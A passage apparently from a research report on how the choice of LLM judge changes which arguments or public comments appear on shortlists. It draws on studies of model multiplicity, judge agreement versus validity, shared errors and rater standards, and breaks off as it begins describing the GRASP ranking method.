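The next step would be to find out what the 38% consists of. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a regression that could be adapted to rankings. For each verdict, it estimates how strongly each case pushes all three models towards that verdict, and how much each model favours it in general. A version for rankings would estimate a strength for each argument, shared by all the judges, and each judge's preference for features such as length, theme, side and the company whose model wrote the argument. If the estimates for side differed widely between judges, they would be disagreeing partly along political lines. Explaining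 any remaining disagreement would require a closer reading of the arguments.

Repeating the experiment with a single familiar criterion in the prompt would show how much of the 38% comes from different readings of "strongest". If the judges' preferences shrank, a clearer prompt would be worth writing. If they stayed the same, the organiser would know that choosing a model also means choosing a standard that the prompt doesn't control.

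## How the choice of judge decides which arguments are read

A difference between two rankings affects a consultation only when someone uses one of them to decide which arguments to show. People submit arguments, a judge ranks them, and the organiser displays those above a cut-off. Readers then reply to the displayed arguments, or officials consider them when making a decision. An argument below the cut-off usually isn't considered further, and readers who never saw it can't object that it is missing.

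### Two arguments and their shortlists

An argument's rank can depend heavily on the judge. One argument for search warrants was that they move the power to search from individual officers to a process with independent oversight, which makes it harder for electoral pressure or internal quotas to shape police searches. Out of twenty arguments, Llama 4 Scout ranked this one 5th, Claude Haiku 4.5 7th, DeepSeek V3.2 17th, MiMo-V2-Flash 19th and GPT-5.2 Chat last.

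If a website shows the top five arguments, its visitors will read this one only if Llama is the judge. If it shows ten, they will also read it if Haiku is the judge. The other three judges rank the argument below sixteenth, so even a list of sixteen would leave it out.

Misra and colleagues give a similar case from a debate about adding a binding "None of the Above" option to national ballots. The argument is that voting systems can count this option like any other, and that the result is easier to interpret and audit than spoiled ballots. Llama ranked it 5th, Gemini 3 Flash 8th, GPT-5.2 Chat 10th, Haiku and DeepSeek both 19th, and MiMo 20th.

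| Arguments shown, out of 20 | Judges who show the warrants argument (of 5) | Judges who show the "None of the Above" argument (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 19 | 4 | 5 |

Haiku ranked the first argument higher than GPT-5.2 Chat did (7th versus 20th) and the second argument lower (19th versus 10th).

In another case, DeepSeek ranked an argument about public funding for art 8th of 40, while GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo both ranked it 33rd. Misra and colleagues chose this case and the one about blockchain voting as illustrations. They looked for arguments whose ranks varied widely between judges under direct ranking, but which their own method, GRASP, placed near the top for every judge.

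The average overlap between shortlists gives a better idea of how often the judge decides whether an argument is shown. In the debates, two judges' top fives had 47.4% of their arguments in common. Six shortlists of five contain 30 places. If argument *i* is on *cᵢ* of the six lists, then

Σ*cᵢ* = 30 and Σ*cᵢ*(*cᵢ* − 1)/2 = 15 × 5 × 0.474 ≈ 35.6,

where the second sum counts the places that the fifteen pairs of judges share. It follows that Σ*cᵢ*² is about 101, and that the lists contain at least 30²/101, or about 8.9, different arguments. An argument on all six lists uses up 15 of the 35.6 shared places, so no more than 2.4 arguments per debate can be on every list.

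Together, these limits mean that at least 8.7 of the 20 arguments in an average debate are on some judges' shortlists but not others'. So for more than 40% of the arguments, whether anyone reads them depends on which of these six judges is used. In the pools, the same calculation gives at least 9.7 arguments out of 40. Most of these arguments probably move less than the one about warrants, but a fall from fifth place to sixth is enough to remove an argument from a shortlist of five.

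### What being read can lead to

In US rulemaking, a comment that officials read can change the law. The Administrative Procedure Act allows anyone to submit "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule. *DOCKET* explains that courts interpret the Act as requiring the agency to respond to significant comments. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments.

This benchmark is built from 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Language models were used to match the comments with the agencies' responses and final rules, and about 18% of comments could be linked to a response. Many comments are near-copies from organised campaigns, so similar comments were also grouped. The share of groups that received a response ranged from about 27% to 87% across agencies.

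Some comments appear to have shaped the final text. Among comments matched to a provision that an agency modified, 10.8% contained wording that went directly into the rule, and the agency adopted the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For comments matched to newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. A language model assigned these labels, and human reviewers confirmed 80% of the direct adoptions in a sample.

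Shared wording doesn't prove that a particular comment caused the change, since several people may have asked for the same thing. But a comment's wording entered the rule 74% of the time when the agency expressed agreement with the comment, compared with 2.6% when it disagreed, and an agency can agree only with comments its staff have read.

An agency's duty to respond to significant comments also limits how it can safely use a ranking. Whether a comment is significant depends on what it says about the rule, but its rank also depends on the other comments. If 40 comments raise significant objections and staff read only the top 20 comments, they will miss at least 20 of the 40, whichever judge ranks them. This might be acceptable if the unread comments repeat objections that staff have already read, but the agency would have to check. A city that picks five arguments for a ballot page usually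 has no such duty, so an argument left off the shortlist may not be considered again.

Different groups also make different kinds of argument, so a judge that favours economic arguments would tend to favour industry. *DOCKET* reports that 63% of industry comments are mainly about costs and other economic effects, and 67% of law firms' comments are mainly about legal authority. Safety is the most common concern of labour unions, at 39%, while individuals spread their comments over many concerns.

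Models differ in whose positions they support when they write comments. The researchers asked several models to comment on proposed rules, then looked at points that both a model and a real commenter had addressed. GPT-5 took the same side as labour unions on 61% of these points, and Llama 3.3 70B on 26%. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with most groups. This result is a reason to test whether judges favour some groups' positions, but it doesn't show that they do, because a model that writes against a position could still rank a good argument for it highly.

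### Sorting comments by theme

Agencies often sort comments by theme before anyone reads them. An official who opens only the comments on food waste, for example, sees only those the model assigned to that theme, much as the reader of a shortlist sees only the arguments the judge selected.

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about the range of foods that shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, the federal aid that helps people on low incomes buy food. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium) read every comment, judged whether it supported the proposal, and named its main argument in one or two words. Each model did this five times, each with a differently worded prompt.

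All four models matched the researchers' labels of support or opposition for about 93% to 96% of a sample of 150 comments. An agency that tested only this would conclude that it could use any of the four.

The models agreed far less about what the comments argued. Najera and colleagues grouped labels with similar meanings and, for each comment, took the group each model had used most often. In a second test, they gave the models 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same set of comments, and ran each model ten times.

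| Result for a comment | Models chose their own labels | Models used the 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four models gave the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| The models gave two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| The models gave three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| The models disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% probably overstates the disagreement. A convenience store worker wrote that the required stock levels would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT labelled the comment "small store burden", Gemini "inventory waste" and the other two "small business impact". All three labels describe the comment fairly. The result also depends on how similar two labels must be to count as one theme, and Najera and colleagues acknowledge they had no principled way to set that threshold.

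The second column is stronger evidence because all the models chose from the same list. They still chose different themes, or disagreed about the comment's stance, for 70% of comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories suppress disagreement about meaning without resolving it. This is plausible for comments that make several points, since each comment can be given only one theme. Letting a model assign two or three themes would be a simple way to test how much of the disagreement comes from this limit.

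Changing the model also altered the labels more than rewording the prompt did. Two sets of labels from the same model with different prompts shared 13% of their combined labels on average, compared with 3% for sets from different models. Some of that gap arises because a model tends to reuse its own phrases.

The study did not have the four models rank arguments, so it can't show how far their shortlists would differ. It does show that testing models on an easy question can miss large differences between them on the question that determines what officials read.

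Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, tried to make this kind of sorting easier to check. They built a system for the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law covering issues such as addictive design and subscription traps. A model read 4,322 submissions and assigned topics to them 15,368 times. It had to support each topic with at least one exact quotation. The researchers found that 99.1% of the resulting 20,951 quotations matched the submissions.

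A reader can therefore trace nearly every quotation to its source. This protects against invented evidence, but it doesn't show whether another model would have picked different passages. Bertaglia and colleagues ran only one model, GPT-5 nano, and leave the comparison with others to future work. Their dashboard can already switch between runs, so an agency could process the same submissions with a second model and compare the results there.

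Several choices in the system affect what a reader finds. A formula scores each paragraph of an attached document by its length and its proportions of letters and digits, and the model normally doesn't receive paragraphs that score below 0.5. The system records everything it skips. Bertaglia and colleagues found that the formula handled ordinary prose well but did worse on tables and itemised recommendations, where a business association may put its main demands. They describe such settings as interpretive choices with real consequences for policy.

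The dashboard's overview page also gives each topic a card with one representative quotation. A reader who goes no further sees only that quotation on the topic.

### When the choice of judge is arbitrary

Misra and colleagues object that when the judge determines which arguments people see, the result is arbitrary. A shortlist is arbitrary in this sense if its contents depend on a choice among equally defensible models and nobody gives a reason for that choice. Showing that judges differ is therefore not enough to establish the objection. If one judge is clearly worse, the organiser has a reason to reject it, and the disagreement is no argument against using a better one.

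StructDebate shows that the contents of a shortlist depend on the choice of judge. It doesn't show whether the six judges are equally defensible, because no people ranked the same arguments. An organiser therefore has no evidence yet for preferring one of them on quality, though a test could provide some. In the food stocking study, Gemini's themes matched the researchers' for 70% of comments, and Mistral's matched for 41%. An agency that accepts the researchers' reading as its standard would have a reason to choose Gemini for that task.

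A growing literature deals with models that perform equally well overall but decide individual cases differently. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on the subject and give a general definition. Two models count as equally good if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every measure of performance that matters:

|performance of model 1 − performance of model 2| ≤ ε.

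They show multiplicity if they still differ by more than a second tolerance in some behaviour with practical consequences, such as their decisions about individuals.

Two of the argument judges that Ocampo and colleagues tested, Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, had almost the same tau with the human rankings (0.30 and 0.32), but they ranked about 18% of argument pairs in opposite orders. An organiser whose only test is agreement with the human rankings can't use it to choose between the two judges, but the choice will move a good number of arguments up or down.

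Medical models provide a more controlled test. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify five kinds of medical image, with 50 models for each combination of image type and four standard designs. The 50 models differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In nearly every case, the differences in their accuracy were not statistically significant.

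The models still disagreed about individual images, giving conflicting answers for 1.2% of blood cell images with one design and 50% of breast ultrasound images with another. For those patients, a diagnosis could depend on a random number. Lockfisch and colleagues point out that picking the single best model would be rational, but that when several are equally good, there is no such reason to pick one over another.

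The 50% figure includes every image on which even one of the 50 models dissented, so two models picked at random would disagree much less often. A small test set can also explain the lack of a significant difference. For breast ultrasound, the accuracy of models with the same design varied by as much as 16%, and some may really have been better than others.

Ganesh and colleagues also distinguish three ways developers choose a model. An intentional choice is based on knowledge of its effects, a conventional choice follows habit or convenience, and an arbitrary choice, such as that of a random seed, has effects nobody can predict. Most choices are a mixture of these. An organiser who keeps the software's default model has made a conventional choice, but the resulting shortlist is still arbitrary by the definition used here, because habit is no reason to show one argument and leave out another.

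Cost is a good reason to use a cheap model instead of an expensive one, but not to choose between two cheap models whose shortlists differ. An organiser could give a better reason by stating which qualities in an argument matter for the consultation and showing that the chosen model follows that standard more closely than the alternatives. The choice could still be mistaken, but participants could then challenge the standard or the evidence that the model follows it.

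### One judge for every consultation

A different problem arises if every organiser chooses the same judge. Ganesh and colleagues, citing work by Creel and Hellman and others, warn that shared conventions can make systems from different developers behave alike, with the same people losing out each time. A person whose way of arguing does poorly with that judge would then be left out of every consultation.

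Suppose a person contributes to ten consultations, each of which shows a shortlist of five out of twenty arguments. If ten unrelated judges rank the arguments, and the person's arguments are typical, the chance of missing all ten shortlists is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Now suppose one judge ranks the arguments in all ten consultations, and its verdict depends entirely on how a person argues. The same 25% of contributors would then appear on every shortlist and the other 75% would miss all ten, even though the number of places is unchanged.

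Real judges fall between these extremes. Their shortlists overlap more than they would by chance, so using different judges would spread the places less evenly than in the first case. A single judge can also rank arguments from the same source differently. Haiku ranked the argument about warrants 7th and the one about "None of the Above" 19th, though GPT-5.2 Pro wrote both in the same plain style. StructDebate's arguments have no human authors, so it can't be used to measure how often a judge would exclude the same person.

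This argument complicates the case for making judges agree. When judges disagree, whether an argument is read in any one consultation can depend on an unexplained choice of judge, but over many consultations a person whom one judge ranks low has a chance of being ranked higher by another. Lockfisch and colleagues similarly note that conflicting predictions, though dangerous in medicine, can help to avoid systemic exclusion elsewhere. A method that made all judges agree would remove this protection unless their shared ranking was fair to different ways of arguing.

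### Objections to the charge of arbitrariness

Human moderators also differ, so a participant's chances have always depended on who was reading. The three Thai bar examiners agreed with one another less than three leading models did. In the food stocking study, the one human annotator changed 21 of 40 labels on a second reading. A language model may well be less arbitrary than a tired official with many comments to read.

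This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI has brought arbitrariness into a process that had none, but it is less convincing as a reason not to check. Having six people read thousands of comments is expensive, whereas an organiser can find out which arguments' rankings depend on the judge by having six models rank a list of forty, which takes six calls. One moderator's preferences also affect only the few events they handle, while one popular model could rank the contributions to thousands.

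Any shortlist has to leave something out. With twenty arguments and five places, fifteen go unread whoever does the ranking, and the argument in sixth place always misses narrowly. That justifies having a cut-off, but not the order of the arguments above it. In the warrants case, the same judges' shortlists include the argument wherever the cut-off falls between seventh and sixteenth place, so within that range, whether it is shown depends on the judge.

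A more serious objection is that choosing among nearly equal arguments may not wrong anyone. If two arguments are about equally good, neither writer has a stronger claim to the last available place, and readers lose little whichever one they see. Tossing a coin would be fair, and choosing a judge arbitrarily is perhaps not much worse.

A study of prisoners in Catalonia supports part of this objection. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained models to predict whether a released prisoner would return to prison for a new crime within five years. They compared 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups on people released in 2019. On average, two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for 91% of these people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

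This is much more agreement than equal accuracy guarantees. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Agreement is at its lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For a large group of models with an average error rate *L*, the minimum is roughly

1 − 2*L*(1 − *L*).

At an error rate of 30%, the models could agree as little as 58% of the time. Singh and Castillo's models agreed much more often because they mostly made mistakes about the same people. Where they disagreed, the person's score was usually close to the threshold between the two predictions, so the models had little basis for a confident prediction either way.

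If argument judges behaved like this, they would mostly disagree about arguments near the cut-off, and the objection would largely succeed. But Singh and Castillo's models were all simple scoring rules trained on the same records, and in each one an additional risk factor could only raise a person's score or leave it unchanged. The StructDebate judges, by contrast, come from six companies. The formula for minimum agreement doesn't apply to them either, because it assumes that every case has two possible answers, one of them correct.

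The warrants ranks don't settle the question either. If all twenty arguments are about equally strong, small differences can move one of them from 5th to 20th. Running each judge several times would help distinguish a near-tie from a real disagreement between judges. The writer of a low-ranked argument has little to complain about if its rank varies from run to run, but has a stronger complaint if each judge gives it the same rank every time.

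The choice also affects readers, because two equally strong arguments can make entirely different points. In the police debate, one might be about internal quotas and the other about the cost of obtaining a warrant. Leaving out the first may not be unfair to its writer, but readers who see only the second won't consider quotas. The objection holds best for arguments that largely repeat each other, so an organiser should check for duplicates before treating the choice as harmless.

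Singh and Castillo suggest resolving disagreement in the prisoner's favour, by using the lowest risk score that any of the models gives. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. A shortlist can't be as generous to everyone, because its places are limited. Showing every argument that at least one of the six StructDebate judges put in its top five would take about nine places or more in an average debate. (Panels and lotteries are other ways to share out the places.)

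### Whether model differences reach human decisions

Even if judges produce different shortlists, the final decision may be the same, because people bring their own knowledge to it and may give an AI system's output little weight. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* at a highly selective US university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application.

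The researchers trained two models on slightly different years of past admissions. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and the two scores differed by an average of 1.49 points across all applicants. A random draw determined which model's score the officers saw for each applicant, and the officers didn't know which model it came from. Among applicants whose scores differed, the researchers could therefore compare those whose officers saw the higher score with those whose officers saw the lower one.

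When officers saw the higher score, the chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as it should have if officers had relied heavily on the scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to who was admitted.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect because admission was so rare. Officers admitted about 4.0% of these applicants when they saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point, but a one-point increase from 4.0% would still improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences.

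The main reason not to apply this finding to shortlists is that the university never used the scores as a cut-off. Officers could read high-scoring applications earlier, but the university did not automatically admit, reject or redirect anyone based on a score. An officer who saw a misleadingly low score could still read the essays and recommendation letters and overrule it. Someone who reads only the top five of twenty arguments on a website can't notice that one of the others was scored too low, because they haven't read it.

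A consultation is more like the admissions case if officials use the ranking only as a reading order and eventually read everything. It is less like it if they run out of time and stop partway down the list. The choice of judge might therefore hardly matter at one agency but decide which arguments get a response at another, even if both use the same model and the same ranking.

People can also be more open to a model's influence than the admissions officers seem to have been. When the annotator in the food stocking study revised those 21 labels, they could see the models' labels and supporting quotations. Of the revised labels, 12 matched a theme that at least one model had already used, and the other 9 were new. For example, the annotator had first labelled one comment as being about the health of less affluent people, but broadened this to the health of the population after a model's quotation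 showed that the label was too narrow. Only one person revised the labels, and there was no comparison round without the models' labels, so some of the changes might have come simply from rereading the comments.

Neither study tests what happens when people see only the arguments a judge has selected. An organiser could test this by randomly assigning visitors to shortlists from two judges and comparing their final votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% support for a proposal, the experiment would need about 1,570 people per shortlist. A smaller consultation could at least compare the two groups' replies to see whether points missing from one shortlist came up in that group's discussion anyway.

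## What agreement between judges proves

An organiser who chooses judges that agree can still get a wrong ranking, because agreement is evidence of reliability, and a correct ranking also needs validity. A method is reliable if repeating it, or using another judge, gives the same answer. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Judges that all ranked arguments by word count would agree perfectly, but their ranking would be useless as a guide to how strong the arguments are.

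### What disagreement rules out

Suppose for now that a single correct order exists. When two judges disagree on the order of a pair, at least one of them is wrong. In the StructDebate pools, two judges disagreed on 33.1% of pairs on average, so their error rates must add up to at least 33.1% on average. The average judge therefore gets at least 16.5% of pairs wrong, or about 129 of the 780, whatever the correct order is.

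Agreement sets no such limit on accuracy, because two judges who order a pair the same way may both be wrong. Suppose each judge gets a share *p* of pairs right, and they disagree on a share *D*. Exactly one of them is right about each pair on which they disagree, so each is right about half of those pairs. Both are then right on a share *p* − *D*/2 of all pairs, and the probability that a shared verdict is correct is

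(*p* − *D*/2) / (1 − *D*).

The table applies this formula to three invented pairs of judges. All of them disagree on 33.1% of pairs, as the StructDebate judges did.

| Pairs each judge gets right | Correlation between their errors | Pairs on which they agree | Probability that a shared verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0 | 67% | 93% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.34 | 67% | 50% |

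The judges in the last row do no better than chance, but they agree on two thirds of pairs because they tend to make the same mistakes. An organiser who knows only how often two judges agree can't tell which row describes them. Finding out requires comparing the judges' choices with correct answers or with people's judgments.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made such comparisons for 21 models, which judged pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred, JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

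The judge that was most consistent from run to run was one of the least accurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated the MT-Bench comparisons (alpha of 0.992). But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, and its kappa with the correct JudgeBench labels was only 0.29. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less consistent from run to run (alpha of 0.958), but swapping the answers changed only 2% of its JudgeBench verdicts, and its kappa with the correct labels was 0.88.

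Norman and colleagues also measured how far raw agreement with the labels exceeds kappa, which corrects for chance. The table gives averages over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 0.44 | 38.6 |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 0.55 | 23.7 |
| RewardBench | 91% | 0.81 | 10.2 |

Chance agreement probably explains only part of the gap on MT-Bench between 83% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.44. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is about a third, as Norman and colleagues assume, a kappa of 0.44 corresponds to a raw agreement of 63%. The treatment of ties would then explain about half the gap.

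On the other two benchmarks, the gap is close to the judges' error rate. When a judge chooses between two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is raw agreement. The gap between *p* and kappa is then 1 − *p*, which is the error rate. The average error rates were 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench, close to the gaps of 23.7 and 10.2. So the gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because the judges made fewer mistakes there. Kappa is still the better figure to report, but subtracting a standard amount from a raw percentage does not correct it.

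A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 came second with a kappa of 0.49 and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth with 0.47. On JudgeBench, Opus came first with 0.88 and Llama came 20th with 0.28, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Judges next to each other in the MT-Bench ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average, so chance could explain many of the smaller moves but is unlikely to explain Llama's fall. A judge that shares people's preferences may be poor at spotting a wrong answer. None of the three benchmarks tests how well a judge ranks arguments in a debate, so a high score on any of them is weak evidence that a judge suits a consultation.

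### Errors that judges share

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose why pupils went wrong in 100 extracts from online maths lessons. The models' kappas with one another were between 0.76 and 0.78, but their kappas with labels agreed by two human raters were only between 0.52 and 0.60. Taking the models' majority verdict didn't help (0.57).

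The models tended to err in the same direction. They concluded too often that a pupil had misunderstood the underlying idea, and not often enough that the extract lacked the information needed for a diagnosis. The human raters judged the information insufficient in 21% of extracts, and the models did so in 9% to 10%. In one extract, the recording became unclear before the pupil had finished a calculation. The human raters gave no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

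That case looks like a plain error. Other cases are less certain, because the two raters' kappa was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences, about the same as the models' agreement with the final labels.

In a larger example, from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in a text classification task. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

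When LLM judges all disagree with a human label, the label is sometimes wrong. In Han and Kim's study of Chatbot Arena, three cheaper judges all went against the user's vote in 15.8% of the 2,351 contests in which none of them called a tie. If each judge had disagreed with the votes independently, the figure would have been 3.5%. Han and Kim warn against treating the gap as proof of a shared bias, since each contest had only one voter. If that person preferred the worse answer, every competent judge would have disagreed with the vote.

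### When agreement is a usable sign of accuracy

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether agreement can still serve as a rough guide to correctness. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants put exam questions to models from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 times per question, and collected 265,000 answers. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rest came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, so the study is mainly about a model's agreement with itself.

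Higher agreement only weakly predicted that the most common answer was right. Spearman's rho between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models, prompts and question sets. The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the lowest value. On GPQA it reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. High agreement does little to identify the right answers when a model nearly always agrees with itself. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) similarly reports that more self-consistent models are more prone to mistakes.

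Agreement was a better guide on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). A likely reason is that two wrong answers seldom coincide on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but often do on GPQA, which has four. This is a problem for comparing arguments in pairs, because two wrong judges always agree if they can only answer A or B.

Ding found that stopping once the answers agreed cut the number of calls by 60% without increasing errors. An organiser could likewise use agreement to decide where further runs are worth paying for, without treating it as proof that the ranking is correct.

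A smaller test compared models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. This is about twice the rate expected from how often each model picked each option. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the evidence was weaker for Claude Opus 4.7. Some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the models look wrong together when they were right.

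### Matching people who disagree

Arguments have no answer key, so researchers usually compare judges with people. Many combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and call a model as good as a person if it agrees with this label as closely as people agree with each other. In November 2026, He and colleagues showed that this comparison favours the model, because the combined label is less noisy than the individual ratings that people are compared with.

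Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings is noise, so that two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5. A model exactly as noisy as one person would have a correlation of 0.65 with the average of six people's ratings, so it would appear to rate arguments better than an individual person does.

He and colleagues found this effect in ratings of how well commit messages explain the reason for a code change. On the 200 messages with the most disputed ratings, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, while people had an alpha of 0.40 with each other. But when the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, the human alpha rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant.

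Selecting only disputed items can also make a model falsely appear better than human raters. On the code summaries that most divided three human raters, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people by 0.43. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the model's place and selected summaries by how much the other two disagreed. That rater also appeared to beat the other two, by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. Selecting items on which two raters disagree lowers the agreement between them, so anyone else looks better by comparison.

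Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the judges in the original studies. He et al. recommend that people continue to review contested items. Those could be a large share of the arguments in a public consultation.

### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* tests something closer to argument ranking. It had 23 models score 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5 for how well they supported the motion. The researchers measured kappa between pairs of human raters, then replaced one member of each pair with a model and measured it again. Some models, including Qwen-2.5-72B, agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with each other. This comparison avoids the problem with combined labels, but the figures are noisy because many pairs of raters had few speeches in common.

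The researchers also used a version of tau to compare each model's scores with the average of 15 human ratings per speech. Larger models generally did better, though OpenAI's o3 did poorly. The stronger models ordered the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by expert debaters about 4 out of 5, as people did. But it gave speeches by GPT-2 (a 2019 model) only about 1.5, nearly two points less than people did. With a cut-off score of 3, the GPT-2 speeches would typically pass if people scored them and fail if Qwen did.

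The judges probably agreed on the order partly because the speeches varied widely in quality, from GPT-2's output to the work of expert debaters. A judge could rank such a mixture well and still be unreliable at telling which of two good arguments is stronger.

In a further test, GPT-4.1 wrote 152 new speeches, and five of the best judges all scored them above the human experts' speeches. The judges came from several companies, so a preference for their own company's model can't explain the whole result. But no people rated the new speeches. The experts' speeches were transcripts of spoken debate, while GPT-4.1 wrote in tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. The researchers suggest this style may have raised the scores. If so, the judges agreed because of a style that a human audience might not prefer.

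### Whose standard the ranking follows

In deliberation, there may be no correct ranking for the judges to find. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue that several assessments of the same argument can be valid, because people bring different values and experiences to it. An organiser then has to ask whose standard the ranking follows and whether that standard suits the consultation.

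The choice of standard also affects how good the judges appear. In the Thai bar examination study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that the models' reliability score depends on whether the strict examiner's reading or that of the other two examiners is treated as correct.

Human labels also reflect someone's standards, and users of a data set often can't find out whose. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 data sets on argument quality, 89 of which contained English texts. The creators of 45 data sets gave no information about the raters' backgrounds, and the creators of only five selected raters to balance some characteristic, such as gender or political views. Only 24 data sets came with each rater's labels, so users of the others can't check whether the raters split into groups. The creators of three data sets excluded raters who disagreed with the rest.

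The data sets also cover persuasion and logic better than the qualities that matter most in deliberation, such as responding to others or working towards a shared decision. None covers whether everyone had an equal opportunity to take part. A judge can therefore match these labels closely and still be untested on what the organiser of a citizens' assembly cares about.

### Disagreement as error or as information

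Some researchers treat disagreement between judges as error that a better method should reduce. This approach works well when a right answer exists. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations did better than any single judge. Misra and colleagues take a similar approach to ranking arguments. They designed GRASP to make rankings depend less on the model, but its rankings show no clear relation to human votes.

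Others regard disagreement as information about the text or the question. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used 13 models to repeat text classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, also labelled the texts. Most of the models agreed with the researchers about as much as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. When the researchers clarified a vague rule, agreement rose among people and between people and models. They therefore suggest using disagreement between models to find unclear rules and choose texts for people to review.

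The study is evidence against treating every disagreement with a human label as the model's mistake. But it used yes-or-no labels with written rules, and argument rankings seldom have such rules. People and models can also both struggle with a question that has a right answer, so shared difficulty doesn't prove that there isn't one.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) gives another reason to think that misreading doesn't explain all disagreement. It compared 21 judges' verdicts on pairs of responses with how they perceived the responses' attributes. Two judges chose different winners in 21.8% of cases when they differed on at least one attribute, and in 14.5% when they agreed on every attribute that the comparison could settle. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise or reflect qualities that the study didn't measure, but some may come from judges who see the same strengths and weigh them differently,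 which more accurate reading wouldn't change.

For arguments, it makes sense to treat stable disagreement between judges as information until there is evidence of a mistake. An organiser can look for mistakes without knowing the correct order of the whole list, because some pairs have a right order under almost any standard. For example, the organiser could take twenty submitted arguments, make a copy of each with its main reason removed, and add the copies to a test list. A judge that often ranked the damaged copy above the original would be making errors, even if every other judge did the same. Disagreement among the judges that rarely made this error would more plausibly reflect different standards, and the organiser could then ask participants which standards they accept.

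## Ranking arguments from scored attacks

Misra and colleagues designed GRASP (Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation) to make rankings depend less on the choice of model. The model answers many narrow questions about how strongly one argument attacks another, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a ranking.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* gives some support for dividing the work this way. It found that models ranking arguments from the text alone only partly reproduce the results of such formulas, and that how well they do so depends heavily on the length of the debate, the order of the arguments and the size of the model.

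### From attack scores to a ranking

GRASP has four steps:

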